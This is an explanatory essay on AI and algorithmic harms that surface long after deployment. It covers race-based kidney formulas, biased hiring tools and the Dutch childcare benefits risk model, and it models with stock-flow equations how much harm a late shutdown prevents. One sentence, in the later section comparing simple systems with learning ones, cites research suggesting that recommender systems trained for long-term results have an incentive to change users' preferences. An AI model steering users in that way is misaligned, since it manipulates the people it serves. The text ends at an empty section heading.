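# AI harms discovered long after deployment, and what a shutdown can still do about them

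## What a late-discovered AI harm is, and what a shutdown does

From 1999, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with formulas that raised the result for Black patients. This made their disease look milder than it was, and some of them waited longer to join the queue for a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for that queue, barred the race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that it took a separate policy, in force from 5 January 2023, to give patients back the time they had lost.

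Those formulas are a few lines of arithmetic, not artificial intelligence. But AI systems now make or shape decisions about large numbers of people in much the same way, for years, and some of the harm they do is discovered long after they went into use. The obvious response is to switch the harmful system off, but how much that helps once the harm has spread depends on what kind of delay is involved.

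A *delayed-onset harm* begins some time after the AI system's action that causes it. A *late-discovered harm* may begin at once, but people recognise it as harm, or trace it to the system, only much later. A harm can be both. The *detection lag* is the time between a system's deployment and the discovery that it causes harm.

Cancer researchers have a similar pair of terms. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, a paper on mobile phones and cancer, separates the induction period (from first exposure until cells turn malignant) from the latency period (from then until symptoms or diagnosis). It adds that in practice researchers can rarely tell the two apart and usually call both "latency". Similarly, an auditor who finds a skewed score in a software system's fifth year may not know whether the skew was there in the first year or arrived with an update. The distinction is still worth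 keeping because a harm can be prevented entirely only before it begins, and one that has begun unnoticed already has victims.

### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a programmer accepts code from an AI assistant, and the code doesn't check who is requesting a file. The program works and passes its tests, and no harm occurs until a stranger requests the file two years later. This is delayed onset in the strict sense, because the harm itself begins long after the assistant's part in it has ended. Withdrawing the assistant would leave the flawed code in place.

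A biased refusal, by contrast, does its harm on the day, but the victim has no way to see it. A rejected job applicant knows only about their own rejection. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform employers use to assess candidates. Roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the tool had passed them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparity, because they looked at outcomes in aggregate.

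A made-up example shows how pooling can hide a gap. Two groups each send 100 applications for each of two jobs. For one job the tool passes 60 from group A and 40 from group B; for the other it passes 40 and 60. Pooled, each group has 100 successes out of 200, and the audit finds nothing, although the tool treated the groups unequally both times. (The example also shows a limit of the 29,000 figure. A comparison with whichever group did best for each position will give every group some shortfall, part of it by chance. The more telling finding is that the Asian applicants' shortfall was the largest.)

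Discovery can also be delayed because each individual effect is too small to notice. A tenant who pays slightly more rent because of an algorithm has no reason to suspect it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues point to evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the same pattern in public services and critical infrastructure, where minor errors and biases compound over a long deployment. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classify a harm as "systemic" if it exists only in aggregate, and as a failure of the system if a wrong output harms the person it concerns.

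Accumulated harm is hard to classify under the two definitions. If each small effect was already a loss, the harm began at once and people discovered it late. If nothing bad happened until the effects passed some threshold, the harm began late too. Which description fits depends on the facts of the case, and often nobody has the data to determine it.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Beyond the individual*, an early account of AI harm that appears late, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. If a facial recognition system works badly on people of colour, someone it wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone the system treats this way. Societal harm is a setback to an interest everybody shares, here the interest in living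 in a society that treats its citizens equally, and it affects even people the system never scanned.

Smuha argues that societal harm often becomes apparent only in the longer term, and usually comes from widespread or repeated use of a system, so no single use appears to be the cause. The delay makes both the harm and its cause harder to identify, especially when outsiders cannot see how the system works. The people directly affected may not report the harm. Many never learn that a system harmed them, or cannot prove it, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Others know, but their own loss is too small to justify a challenge, which she calls the threshold problem.

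Smuha compares such harm to pollution, where one discharge may do little and the damage from many may take years to become visible. Environmental law requires impact assessments, funds public monitoring, and lets members of the public challenge certain decisions without proving a personal loss, so it doesn't depend on an injured individual suing. She proposes similar measures for AI, but concedes that damage to equality or the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Her argument explains why nobody complains better than it explains how long such harm takes to appear, because it rests on three worked examples and she measures no delay.

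The terms "systemic" and "delayed" harm come from Chan and colleagues, who define a systemic harm as one "pervasively embedded in society" and a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". They focus on "agentic" systems, which pursue goals with little step-by-step instruction, but argue that even low-stakes decision systems can do such harm, because each action looks trivial while the total can be destructive and hard to fix. Read strictly, their definition of delayed harm covers only harms that begin late. A biased refusal has an immediate impact, even if it takes ten years to discover. But they list unfair hiring decisions among their examples of systemic and delayed harms, so they probably meant something looser. Because their definition doesn't clearly cover late discovery, a separate term is needed for it.

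Later work has mostly refined these distinctions. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, contrast harms that appear seconds after a query to a language model with systemic ones that build up over years. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, treat the time a harm takes to manifest and its invisibility as separate properties, which is close to the division between late onset and late discovery. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), on the emotional effects of AI systems, goes further, claiming that short-term and long-term harms differ in kind because the timescale determines whether the person can perceive the harm at all. A person knows when a single chatbot reply upsets them, but has no obvious moment at which to notice their sense of self shifting over a year of conversations.

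It is unclear how common these harms are. After reviewing 86 papers, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, concluded that systemic risks tend to be cumulative rather than sudden and rarely have a single source. But they aimed to describe what scholars write and did not judge whether it is plausible. Public databases of AI incidents can't answer the question either, because most of their entries come from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that harms such as a slowly forming dependency on a chatbot rarely produce a discrete event that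 anyone could report.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Insiders know about some harms long before the public does. In 2020, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents are part of a lawsuit by US school districts, and the filings allege that Meta then shut the research down. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, quoted by TechSpot, says the company abandoned the study because its method was flawed, and denies that it hid the findings.

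If the school districts are right, Meta discovered the harm in 2020 and the public learned of it in November 2025. Either date can mark the end of the detection lag. The insiders' date matters for a shutdown because insiders can order one. The public's date matters more to people who might seek compensation, since they can't act on a harm they don't know about. If Meta is right about the method, 2020 may not count as a discovery at all. A figure for detection lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who discovered the harm and on what evidence.

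The kidney formulas raise another difficulty, because the medical profession considered them acceptable when it adopted them. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race adjustment to a 1999 equation that raised estimated kidney function by 21% for every Black patient. Its creators justified the adjustment by saying that Black people have greater muscle mass on average. A joint task force of two kidney organisations did not recommend dropping race until 2021, and some experts at the time saw the change as an unscientific concession to racial justice advocates.

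Under Smuha's definition, whether it was a harm in 1999 depends on when the setback became wrongful, which people could argue about indefinitely. It seems better to count the setback itself, because a patient who joined the queue two years late lost those two years whatever the profession believed. That makes this a late-discovered harm, one that people judged to be wrong only later. The patient's claim to the lost time can be settled without deciding whether doctors who followed accepted guidance deserve blame.

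Some harms never have their cause established. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have evidence both for and against social media's role in mental illness and political polarisation. In cases like these the detection lag never ends, and the accurate label is *suspected harm*, which shouldn't be treated as "no harm". Where the evidence can't support even a rough estimate, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts abstain, so that nobody mistakes missing data for safety.

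Official definitions handle these cases inconsistently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public", which on its face excludes both slow harms and harms that only insiders know about. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, allows for a "series of events" but requires that the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm, so it can include cases where the cause is disputed. The causes of slow harms are the hardest to prove, so a count of only proven cases will miss more slow harms than sudden ones.

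### What stopping a system does

*Shutdown capability* means the technical means and the legal power to stop a deployed system. A regulator may have the legal power to ban a model but no practical way to reach copies that people have already downloaded. Some laws now require certain systems to have a stop function, which provides the technical means but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it in time.

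A successful shutdown prevents new harm by ending the system's decisions and outputs. After July 2022, for example, Black patients in the United States faced the same threshold for the transplant queue as everyone else. But a shutdown does not undo harm already done.

Decisions made using an AI system stand after a shutdown until somebody reopens them. If a hiring tool rejected an applicant in March, switching it off in June does not get the application reconsidered. Text and code that the system produced remain wherever people saved them. Habits also remain, such as staff trusting a score or users organising their evenings around a feed. A shutdown does not cancel debts either. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents faced repayment demands that no change to the software could cancel.

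Even new harm may continue after a shutdown, because organisations that stop one system usually need a replacement. Hospitals could drop the old kidney formula because a race-neutral one was ready. Users of language models may not have an unbiased replacement. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Mika Facchini had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months. The bias persisted in the successors of retired models, but its size and form changed significantly. A company that replaces a biased model with the next version therefore may not have stopped the harm, and it can no longer use its old audit to judge how large the bias is.

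Repairing the harm is a separate task from shutting the system down, and the kidney case shows how much repair can achieve. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 transplant candidates had waiting time restored from January 2023 to June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the researchers behind those figures linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

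The correction also missed many people. Obayemi and colleagues found that the transplant network had identified 274 patients at one large Chicago centre as candidates for it, but only 109 got waiting time back. The centre had no qualifying laboratory record for 104 of the others. Another 26 had left the waiting list, 26 already had a transplant, and nine had died.

### Why simple automated systems belong here

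Smuha confined her article to AI that learns from data. That boundary is too narrow for studying late discovery, since none of the three sources of delay requires machine learning. A fixed formula can disadvantage people who never see the comparison that would reveal it, and a crude data-matching program can repeat a small error a million times. Chan and colleagues say that automated decision-making in general can produce diffuse and long-term harms similar to those they expect from more agentic systems. There has also been more time to discover the harms of older systems. The kidney formulas were in use for over two decades before the ban, whereas a slow harm from a language model released last year would have had little time to become visible.

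The comparison with simple systems has limits. Simple systems don't learn to steer the people who use them, while Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that recommender systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to change users' preferences. Errors made by simple systems are also easier to repair, and the kidney case is probably close to the best repair possible. Anyone with a patient's old blood test can run the corrected kidney formula and work out when that patient should have joined the queue. If a provider has changed or withdrawn a language model, it may be impossible to rerun the original decision, let alone establish what a fair one would have been.

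## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Like the kidney formulas, the scoring system involved was fairly simple. Hospitals could correct the formulas' errors by rerunning a calculation, but the damage to the Dutch parents included debt, eviction and divorce, and the state is still paying for it six years after the system stopped. People often cite the case as an example of the harm an algorithm can do, so it matters how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

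### The benefit

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. The benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which examines the algorithm's part in the scandal. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later. Parents who received too much have to repay the excess.

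Paying first and checking later relies on trust, which makes the system easy to abuse. In the so-called Bulgarian fraud, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that the office had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, partly because of political choices, and that this affair strengthened that focus.

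### How the model chose whom to check

In April 2013 the office began using a risk classification model to decide which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Every month, before payments went out, the model compared new applications and requested changes with earlier ones that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scored close to zero. The junior finance minister in charge of benefits put the average at 0.05 in a November letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for that month.

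The model used several dozen indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and the distance between home and daycare. It looked for cut-off values. If errors were more common when the daycare was over 10 kilometres away, for instance, it raised the score beyond that distance. The parent's own contribution to the cost often weighed heavily, because staff found more errors among parents who contributed little. Poor families contribute little because the state covers most of their bill.

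Another indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and a "no" alone could never get an application selected. The office had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because its staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. But nationality affects entitlement only through the right to live in the country, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator that checked whether a foreign applicant was living there lawfully. The authority judged the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory.

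The model was also "self-learning". As staff checked more applications, the office added the results to the training examples, and the weights changed. Data analysts chose the candidate indicators, so the model was less independent than it sounds in Amnesty's description of a system that changed itself autonomously. Each round of training produced a scorecard, a table of points that the office applied to every application. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards for the period from March 2016 to April 2019. The model was a modest form of machine learning, much closer to a credit score than to a language model.

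The bigger problem was the model's training data. In a second letter in December, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explained that some of the first training examples came from the forerunner of the office's register of fraud signals. Later examples included people the model itself had selected and people on a watch list, whose applications staff always checked by hand. The model was therefore learning partly from the office's existing suspicions. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which must have helped, but it judged those by the same strict rules.

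### What followed a high score

Caseworkers who received a selected application knew neither its score nor the reasons for it. New applicants had to wait for their money, sometimes for months. Accounts differ on what happened to parents who already received the benefit. Amnesty says their payments were suspended, while the State Secretary for Finance told parliament that they kept receiving the old amount and had to wait only for any increase they had requested.

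The caseworker then asked for documents. If the parents didn't send them, or the office lost them, the office could cut or stop the benefit. By law, the office had to send a reminder first and wait for the deadline to pass. But *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of old case files by the benefits office, found that some teams had stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder. Often the office sent no reminder. In the study's sample of childcare cases that the model had selected, 221 parents gave no reply or an incomplete one, and the office reminded 71 of them.

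Until October 2019 the office also applied the law in an all-or-nothing way. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €11,000. If the family paid only €900 of its €1,000 share, the office could declare the whole application invalid and reclaim all €11,000 instead of asking for the unpaid €100. A missing signature could have the same result. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law for years, so going to court didn't help.

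Poorer families had received more, so they had more to repay, often tens of thousands of euros. Many also couldn't get a payment plan suited to their means. Amnesty found that when parents the office considered fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it labelled them by default as acting with "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out such a plan. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt.

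### How it came to light

The dates below come from Amnesty International, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the letters of the Staatssecretaris van Financiën.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | The benefits office starts using the model |
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the citizenship indicator |
| May 2016 to June 2017 | Four advisory bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly push people into serious debt |
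| August 2017 | The national ombudsman criticises the office's harsh treatment of 232 families |
| 2018 | The scandal reaches the wider public |
| October 2018 | The office drops the citizenship indicator for childcare benefit |
| October 2019 | The all-or-nothing reading of the law ends |
| November 2019 | The office stops using the model |
| July 2020 | The office formally ends the model; the data protection authority publishes its report |
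| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee calls the injustice unprecedented |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |

The debts came to light well before the discrimination. The four warnings of 2016 and 2017 were about how the benefits system put people into debt, and someone could have read them all without learning that a model existed. The detection lag for the model's discriminatory use of nationality was seven years and three months, counted from the model's first use in April 2013 to the data protection authority's report in July 2020. The office had less excuse than outsiders, because the deputy ombudsman had raised the subject of discrimination in the first year. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

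A false answer accounts for part of the delay. The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 and asked the tax authority about it, which replied in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that the tax authority had misled investigators several times.

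The office also didn't examine who was getting the highest scores until November 2019, when an advisory committee asked, although it had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in. It then listed the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, something it could have done in 2013. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented.

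The list also shows that removing the citizenship indicator helped little. It was dropped from the childcare model in October 2018, after training showed that it no longer predicted errors, yet non-citizens were still over-represented among the top scorers in 2019. Other indicators can carry much of the same information. A government analysis in 2022 found that one of them, linked to the citizen service number, had a discriminatory effect of its own. The State Secretary for Finance attributed part of the pattern to demographics, since people with low incomes receive the highest benefits, but could not rule out bias in the model.

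### How much of the harm the model caused

Amnesty has good reason to stress the algorithm, but calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not claim that all the harm came from discrimination. The model selected whom to check, but the size of the debts came from the rules, under which a missing €100 became a debt of €11,000.

The benefits office's figures fit this. Over its lifetime the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The selected applications came from just over 80,000 people. By January 2024 the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 of those people as victims of the scandal. That is an eighth of the 43,753 victims it had recognised by the end of 2025. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the model will also have selected some of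 the people recognised later. But some of the 5,500 may have got into trouble through a different check in a different year.

The same study compared childcare applications selected by the model with others that the office had picked only because the benefit was large. Among the model's selections, 146 of 500 applicants were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. It found no sign that caseworkers treated parents selected by the model more harshly, and caseworkers phoned those parents slightly more often.

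This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases for each outcome, such as benefits stopped, reduced or unchanged. Their comparison can therefore show that parents who lost their benefits had similar experiences afterwards, but not whether the model made them more likely to lose their benefits. They also did not assess whether the model's selections were justified. Two outside professors reviewed the work, but the office was examining its own files.

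Parents received an "intent or gross negligence" label after about 12% of the model's childcare selections, but after only 1% of its rent benefit selections. Childcare debts were larger, and the study suggests that this explains the difference, because the rules for some periods applied the label automatically to debts above a certain amount.

Much of the scandal also happened without the model. A special team investigated suspected organised fraud, usually around a childcare provider, and the office could then check all the parents who used that provider. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën told parliament that these investigations did not use the model. They did use nationality. After one alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, which took only a database query to identify them.

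The model directly caused unequal treatment. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality, one of them in the model. The minister accepted that non-citizens had been more likely to face a manual check and that this should never have happened. In Smuha's terms, the unequal treatment is a societal harm as well as an individual one, and it would have been a harm even if every check had ended well for the person checked.

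The model may also have added to the financial damage. Staff numbers limited how many applications the office could check, so it would probably have checked about as many without the model, but different ones. However, the model was designed to find applications with errors, and errors ruined people under the all-or-nothing rule. A check on an application the model selected was therefore presumably more dangerous for the family than a random check. The office did check some applications at random, and comparing how often it cut or stopped benefits in each group would show how much more dangerous. The available evidence links the model more strongly to who was harmed than to how badly they were harmed.

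### What stopping the model alone would have changed

If the office had switched the model off in mid-2016, after the first warnings, its staff would still have had applications to check, and they already had another way to choose them, which was by the size of the benefit. Switching the model off would have spared some non-citizens. But the largest benefits go to families with low incomes and a lot of childcare, so many of the people selected would have been much like those the model chose, and they would have faced the same rule.

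A shutdown would have changed little for parents already caught. They would still have owed the money, and those with the "intent" label would still have had no suitable payment plan. Many also had a flag in their file, which a caseworker could add after a check and which sent every later application or change to manual review. Caseworkers added this flag in 233 of the 600 childcare cases in the study's model group, compared with 186 of 600 in the other group. The flag worked without the model, so a shutdown would not have removed it. The office has since made a small repair by deleting all flags more than a year old.

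Dropping the all-or-nothing rule in 2016 would almost certainly have reduced the financial harm more than stopping the model. If the office had kept the model but dropped the rule, the family that was €100 short would have owed about €100. Non-citizens would still have faced more checks and delays, which is reason enough to stop such a system.

The events of 2019 can't settle the question, because the rule and the model ended within weeks of each other. The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not in response to the harm. Management made the stop permanent in July 2020, on the grounds that the model did not comply with European privacy law. By then the model had done most of the damage it could do.

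### The repair

The compensation agency, known as UHT, received 69,577 applications. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, including about 14,740 whom its quick first check had missed. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), damages for financial loss are 25% of the amount by which the office disadvantaged the parent, and damages for distress are €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted. Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. About 60% got that minimum, while 1,864 got more than €90,000, and the average was about €40,400.

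The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Only about €1.7 billion of that was the basic compensation just described. The operation also takes over debts, pays for additional damage, and supports children, former partners and surviving relatives. The government had made €11.6 billion available in total and did not expect to need more.

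The government aims to have compensated all parents financially by the end of 2027, which looks difficult. Parents whose losses exceed the basic compensation can claim for additional damage. In the latest figures, from a letter of 3 July 2026, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) reported more than 20,000 such claims and expected about 26,000. By March, 3,300 parents had completed this stage. To finish on time, the settlement schemes would have to close well over 1,000 cases a month for a year and a half. In its first half-year, one new scheme, MijnHerstel, dealt with just over 500 parents, about 75 of whom signed a settlement. The government estimated that without the new schemes, the old committee for additional damage would have needed another ten to twenty years.

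The agency has also struggled to meet its legal deadlines. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case within a set period, and it had missed the new deadline 14,083 times. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

None of this money compensates people for being selected by the model. Amnesty objected in 2021 that the scheme offered no redress for the discrimination itself. In December 2024 the benefits office still considered it an open question whether people should receive anything for that, and was watching how the student finance agency handled a similar problem.

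In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported the opposite concern, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If the office had stopped a parent's benefit for not responding to a letter, and could not later show that it had sent the letter, this could count towards recognising the parent as a victim. Mailing records now show that the office did send some of those letters. In a written response, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, because a record of a standard letter doesn't show whether or how the parent replied. The Staatssecretaris added that a stop for non-response was one possible reason for finding that the office had been biased against a parent, but not a ground for recognition in itself, and that nobody can tell from the files how many parents were recognised for that reason alone.

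The government has also refused to reassess the parents, because it had promised them they could keep the money and did not want to cause new anxiety or delay. The choice is defensible, but it means nobody will establish how many payments were mistaken. If NRC's figure is right, nearly half of the 43,753 recognised victims should not have been recognised, and every estimate of the model's share based on that count, including the one-eighth above, is less certain than it appears.

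## How much harm a late shutdown can still prevent

The Dutch benefits office stopped its model after more than six years, when most of the damage was done. Stopping it may still have done a lot of good, depending on how much more harm the model would have caused if it had kept running, and on what happened afterwards to the harm it had already caused. A short equation helps to separate the two.

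### Harm as water in a bath

The *flow of harm* from an automated system is the new harm it causes each month. The *stock of harm* is all the harm it has caused so far that has neither healed nor been put right. A shutdown stops the flow but doesn't remove the stock, just as turning off a tap stops a bath from filling but doesn't empty it. Harm can also increase after a shutdown, for example when people copy a false claim from each other.

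In symbols:

dS/dt = f(t) + gS − dS

S is the stock of harm, and dS/dt is the speed at which it changes. f(t) is the flow of new harm from the running system, g is the rate at which existing harm spreads by itself, and d is the rate at which it heals or people repair it. (The d in the last term is an ordinary number, unrelated to the d's in dS/dt.)

Suppose S is the number of people with a false entry in their file, currently 1,000. The system adds 100 people a month. Other databases copy false entries at a rate of 2% a month, so g is 0.02, and staff correct 5% a month, so d is 0.05. Over the next month, copying adds about 20 people and corrections remove about 50, so with the 100 the system adds, S rises to about 1,070.

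If the operator shuts the system down at time T, f drops to zero. What remains is the *residual harm*, which changes like this:

S(t) = S(T) × e^((g−d)(t−T))

After a shutdown, whether the residual harm shrinks or grows depends only on the difference between its growth rate g and its decay rate d. If d is larger by 0.05 a month, 1,000 cases shrink to 549 in a year. Some effects of recommender systems may behave this way, since people in the disputed Meta and Nielsen study reported feeling better after a week without Facebook. If g and d are equal, the harm stays as it is, like the Dutch repayment demands, which remained after the model was shut down. If g is larger by the same 0.05 a month, 1,000 cases grow to 1,822 in a year even though the system is off. AI-generated falsehoods can spread like this when other websites copy them and developers train new models on the copies.

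### A stop at month 48

Suppose a system would run for 60 months, but its operator discovers the harm and stops the system at month 48. If we ignore g and d for now, the share of new harm that the stop prevents depends on how the flow of new harm changes over time.

| Pattern of new harm | Years 1 to 4 | Year 5 | Share prevented by the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 parts | 1 part | 20% |
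| Doubles every 12 months | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 parts | 16 parts | about 52% |
| Everyone scored once, at launch | nearly all | almost none | almost nothing |

The middle row describes a system whose use and harm both double every year. The fifth year causes more harm than the first four combined (16/31 of the total). The bottom row could describe a lender that scores all its customers on the first day and never revises their credit limits. Switching off the software four years later would help only the few customers who would have joined after that.

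The detection lag, counted here from deployment to the operator's discovery of the harm, is 48 months in all three cases. So we can't tell how much harm a shutdown prevented just from knowing that it came late.

The least certain number in the example is the 60, because nobody can observe how long the system would have run without the stop. If it would have run for ten years, the same stop would prevent 60% of the harm, assuming a constant flow. Operators also have a reason to say that they were about to replace the system anyway. If the replacement causes half as much harm as the old system, the stop prevents half as much as it would with a harmless replacement.

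Reintroducing g and d changes the result again. The next table compares the stock of harm at month 60 with and without the stop, assuming a constant 100 new cases a month.

| Existing harm | Stock without a stop | Stock after a stop at month 48 | Cases avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heals by 5% a month | 1,900 | 998 | 902 (47%) |
| Stays | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 (20%) |
| Grows by 5% a month | 38,171 | 36,527 | 1,644 (4%) |

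A late shutdown prevents the most cases when harm grows by itself, because each case it prevents would have led to others. It prevents 1,644 cases in that situation, but only 4% of the total, so people could cite the percentage to call it pointless or the count to defend it. The number of people spared seems the better guide to whether to stop a system, since they gain just as much however many others it is too late to help. The percentage is more useful for judging how much harm would remain to be addressed.

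### The pollution economics behind the equation

The equation comes from work on pollutants that build up in the environment. In *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1971) described a stock of pollution that grows with production and shrinks with clean-up spending and natural decay. Their decay rate, b, corresponds to d minus g here, if deliberate repair is left out. They usually assumed that b was not negative, but noted that it could be negative for bacterial contamination, because bacteria multiply.

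When decay is very fast, the stock hardly matters and the problem is controlling the flow. Their extreme example is noise, which ends when the machine stops. However late it comes, a shutdown prevents all further harm of this kind. At the other extreme, something goes on causing damage after people have stopped using it, which the economist Matthew Edel, whom they cite, called "overdurability".

Keeler and colleagues also examined pollutants such as the insecticide DDT, which helps farmers when they apply it but does harm as it accumulates. They found that if the accumulated stock is above a critical level, the best policy is to ban the pollutant until the stock decays to that level, then gradually allow some use again. The faster the pollutant decays, the higher the critical level and the weaker the case for a ban. DDT decays so slowly that banning it altogether might be close to the best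 policy.

There is more reason to shut a system down when the harm it causes is permanent, because each additional unit of harm would last longer. This result is counterintuitive because a shutdown also leaves more harm behind in that case, but that harm was done before the shutdown and doesn't reduce what the shutdown can still prevent.

The DDT result is a limited guide to AI. It assumes the regulator knows how large the stock is, but nobody knows that before the harm is discovered. It also weighs the harm against the benefits of use, which makes sense for a pesticide but not for unlawful discrimination, because the law sets no acceptable level of discrimination.

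Repair can be more effective than a shutdown, at least in theory. The growing harm in the table reaches 20,046 cases at month 48. If the operator keeps the system running but repairs enough cases for the existing stock to shrink by 5% a month instead of growing by 5%, the stock would be about 11,900 at month 60, compared with 36,527 after a shutdown without repair. Combining the shutdown with repair would reduce it to about 11,000.

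But the operator would have to repair about 2,000 cases in the first month. The equation assumes that repair speeds up in proportion to the stock, which is plausible for natural healing but rarely for caseworkers. Keeler and colleagues modelled clean-up more realistically, with each unit of spending removing a fixed amount of pollution. An agency with a fixed staff repairs roughly the same number of cases each month however long the queue is, so it will never clear the queue if harm spreads faster than that.

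*Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls* (Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser, 2007) studies problems in which people can both reduce the flow of new damage and repair damage already done. The best policy in its model combines occasional restoration with a continuing but varying effort to limit new damage. For an AI system, this suggests that shutting it down and compensating its victims are not substitutes for each other.

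### Why people misjudge accumulation

Many people find even the simple version of this reasoning difficult. In *Risk communication on climate*, Sterman (2008) told participants that human emissions of carbon dioxide were roughly double the amount that nature removes, and asked them to sketch the emissions path that would stabilise the amount in the atmosphere. Emissions would have to fall until they matched removal, just as a bath stops filling only when water drains as fast as it flows in. But 84% drew patterns that broke the rules of accumulation. Sterman notes that the task requires no calculus or climate science. In earlier experiments by Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, fewer than half of participants could use graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bath to correctly sketch how much it held over time.

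Part of the difficulty may lie in the graphs. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that small changes to the task greatly reduced the errors, and that most participants found the right answer when they received the problem in words. People may therefore understand accumulation better than the 84% indicates.

These experiments were about baths and carbon dioxide, so it is a guess that people misjudge AI shutdowns in the same way. If they do, they may wrongly assume either that the harm ends when the system is shut down or that a shutdown no longer matters because so much harm has already built up.

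### Models of AI that come close

Several researchers have built models of AI harm that include parts of the equation. These models are mostly about how fast to adopt a technology, and none of the models below estimates how much harm a late shutdown would prevent.

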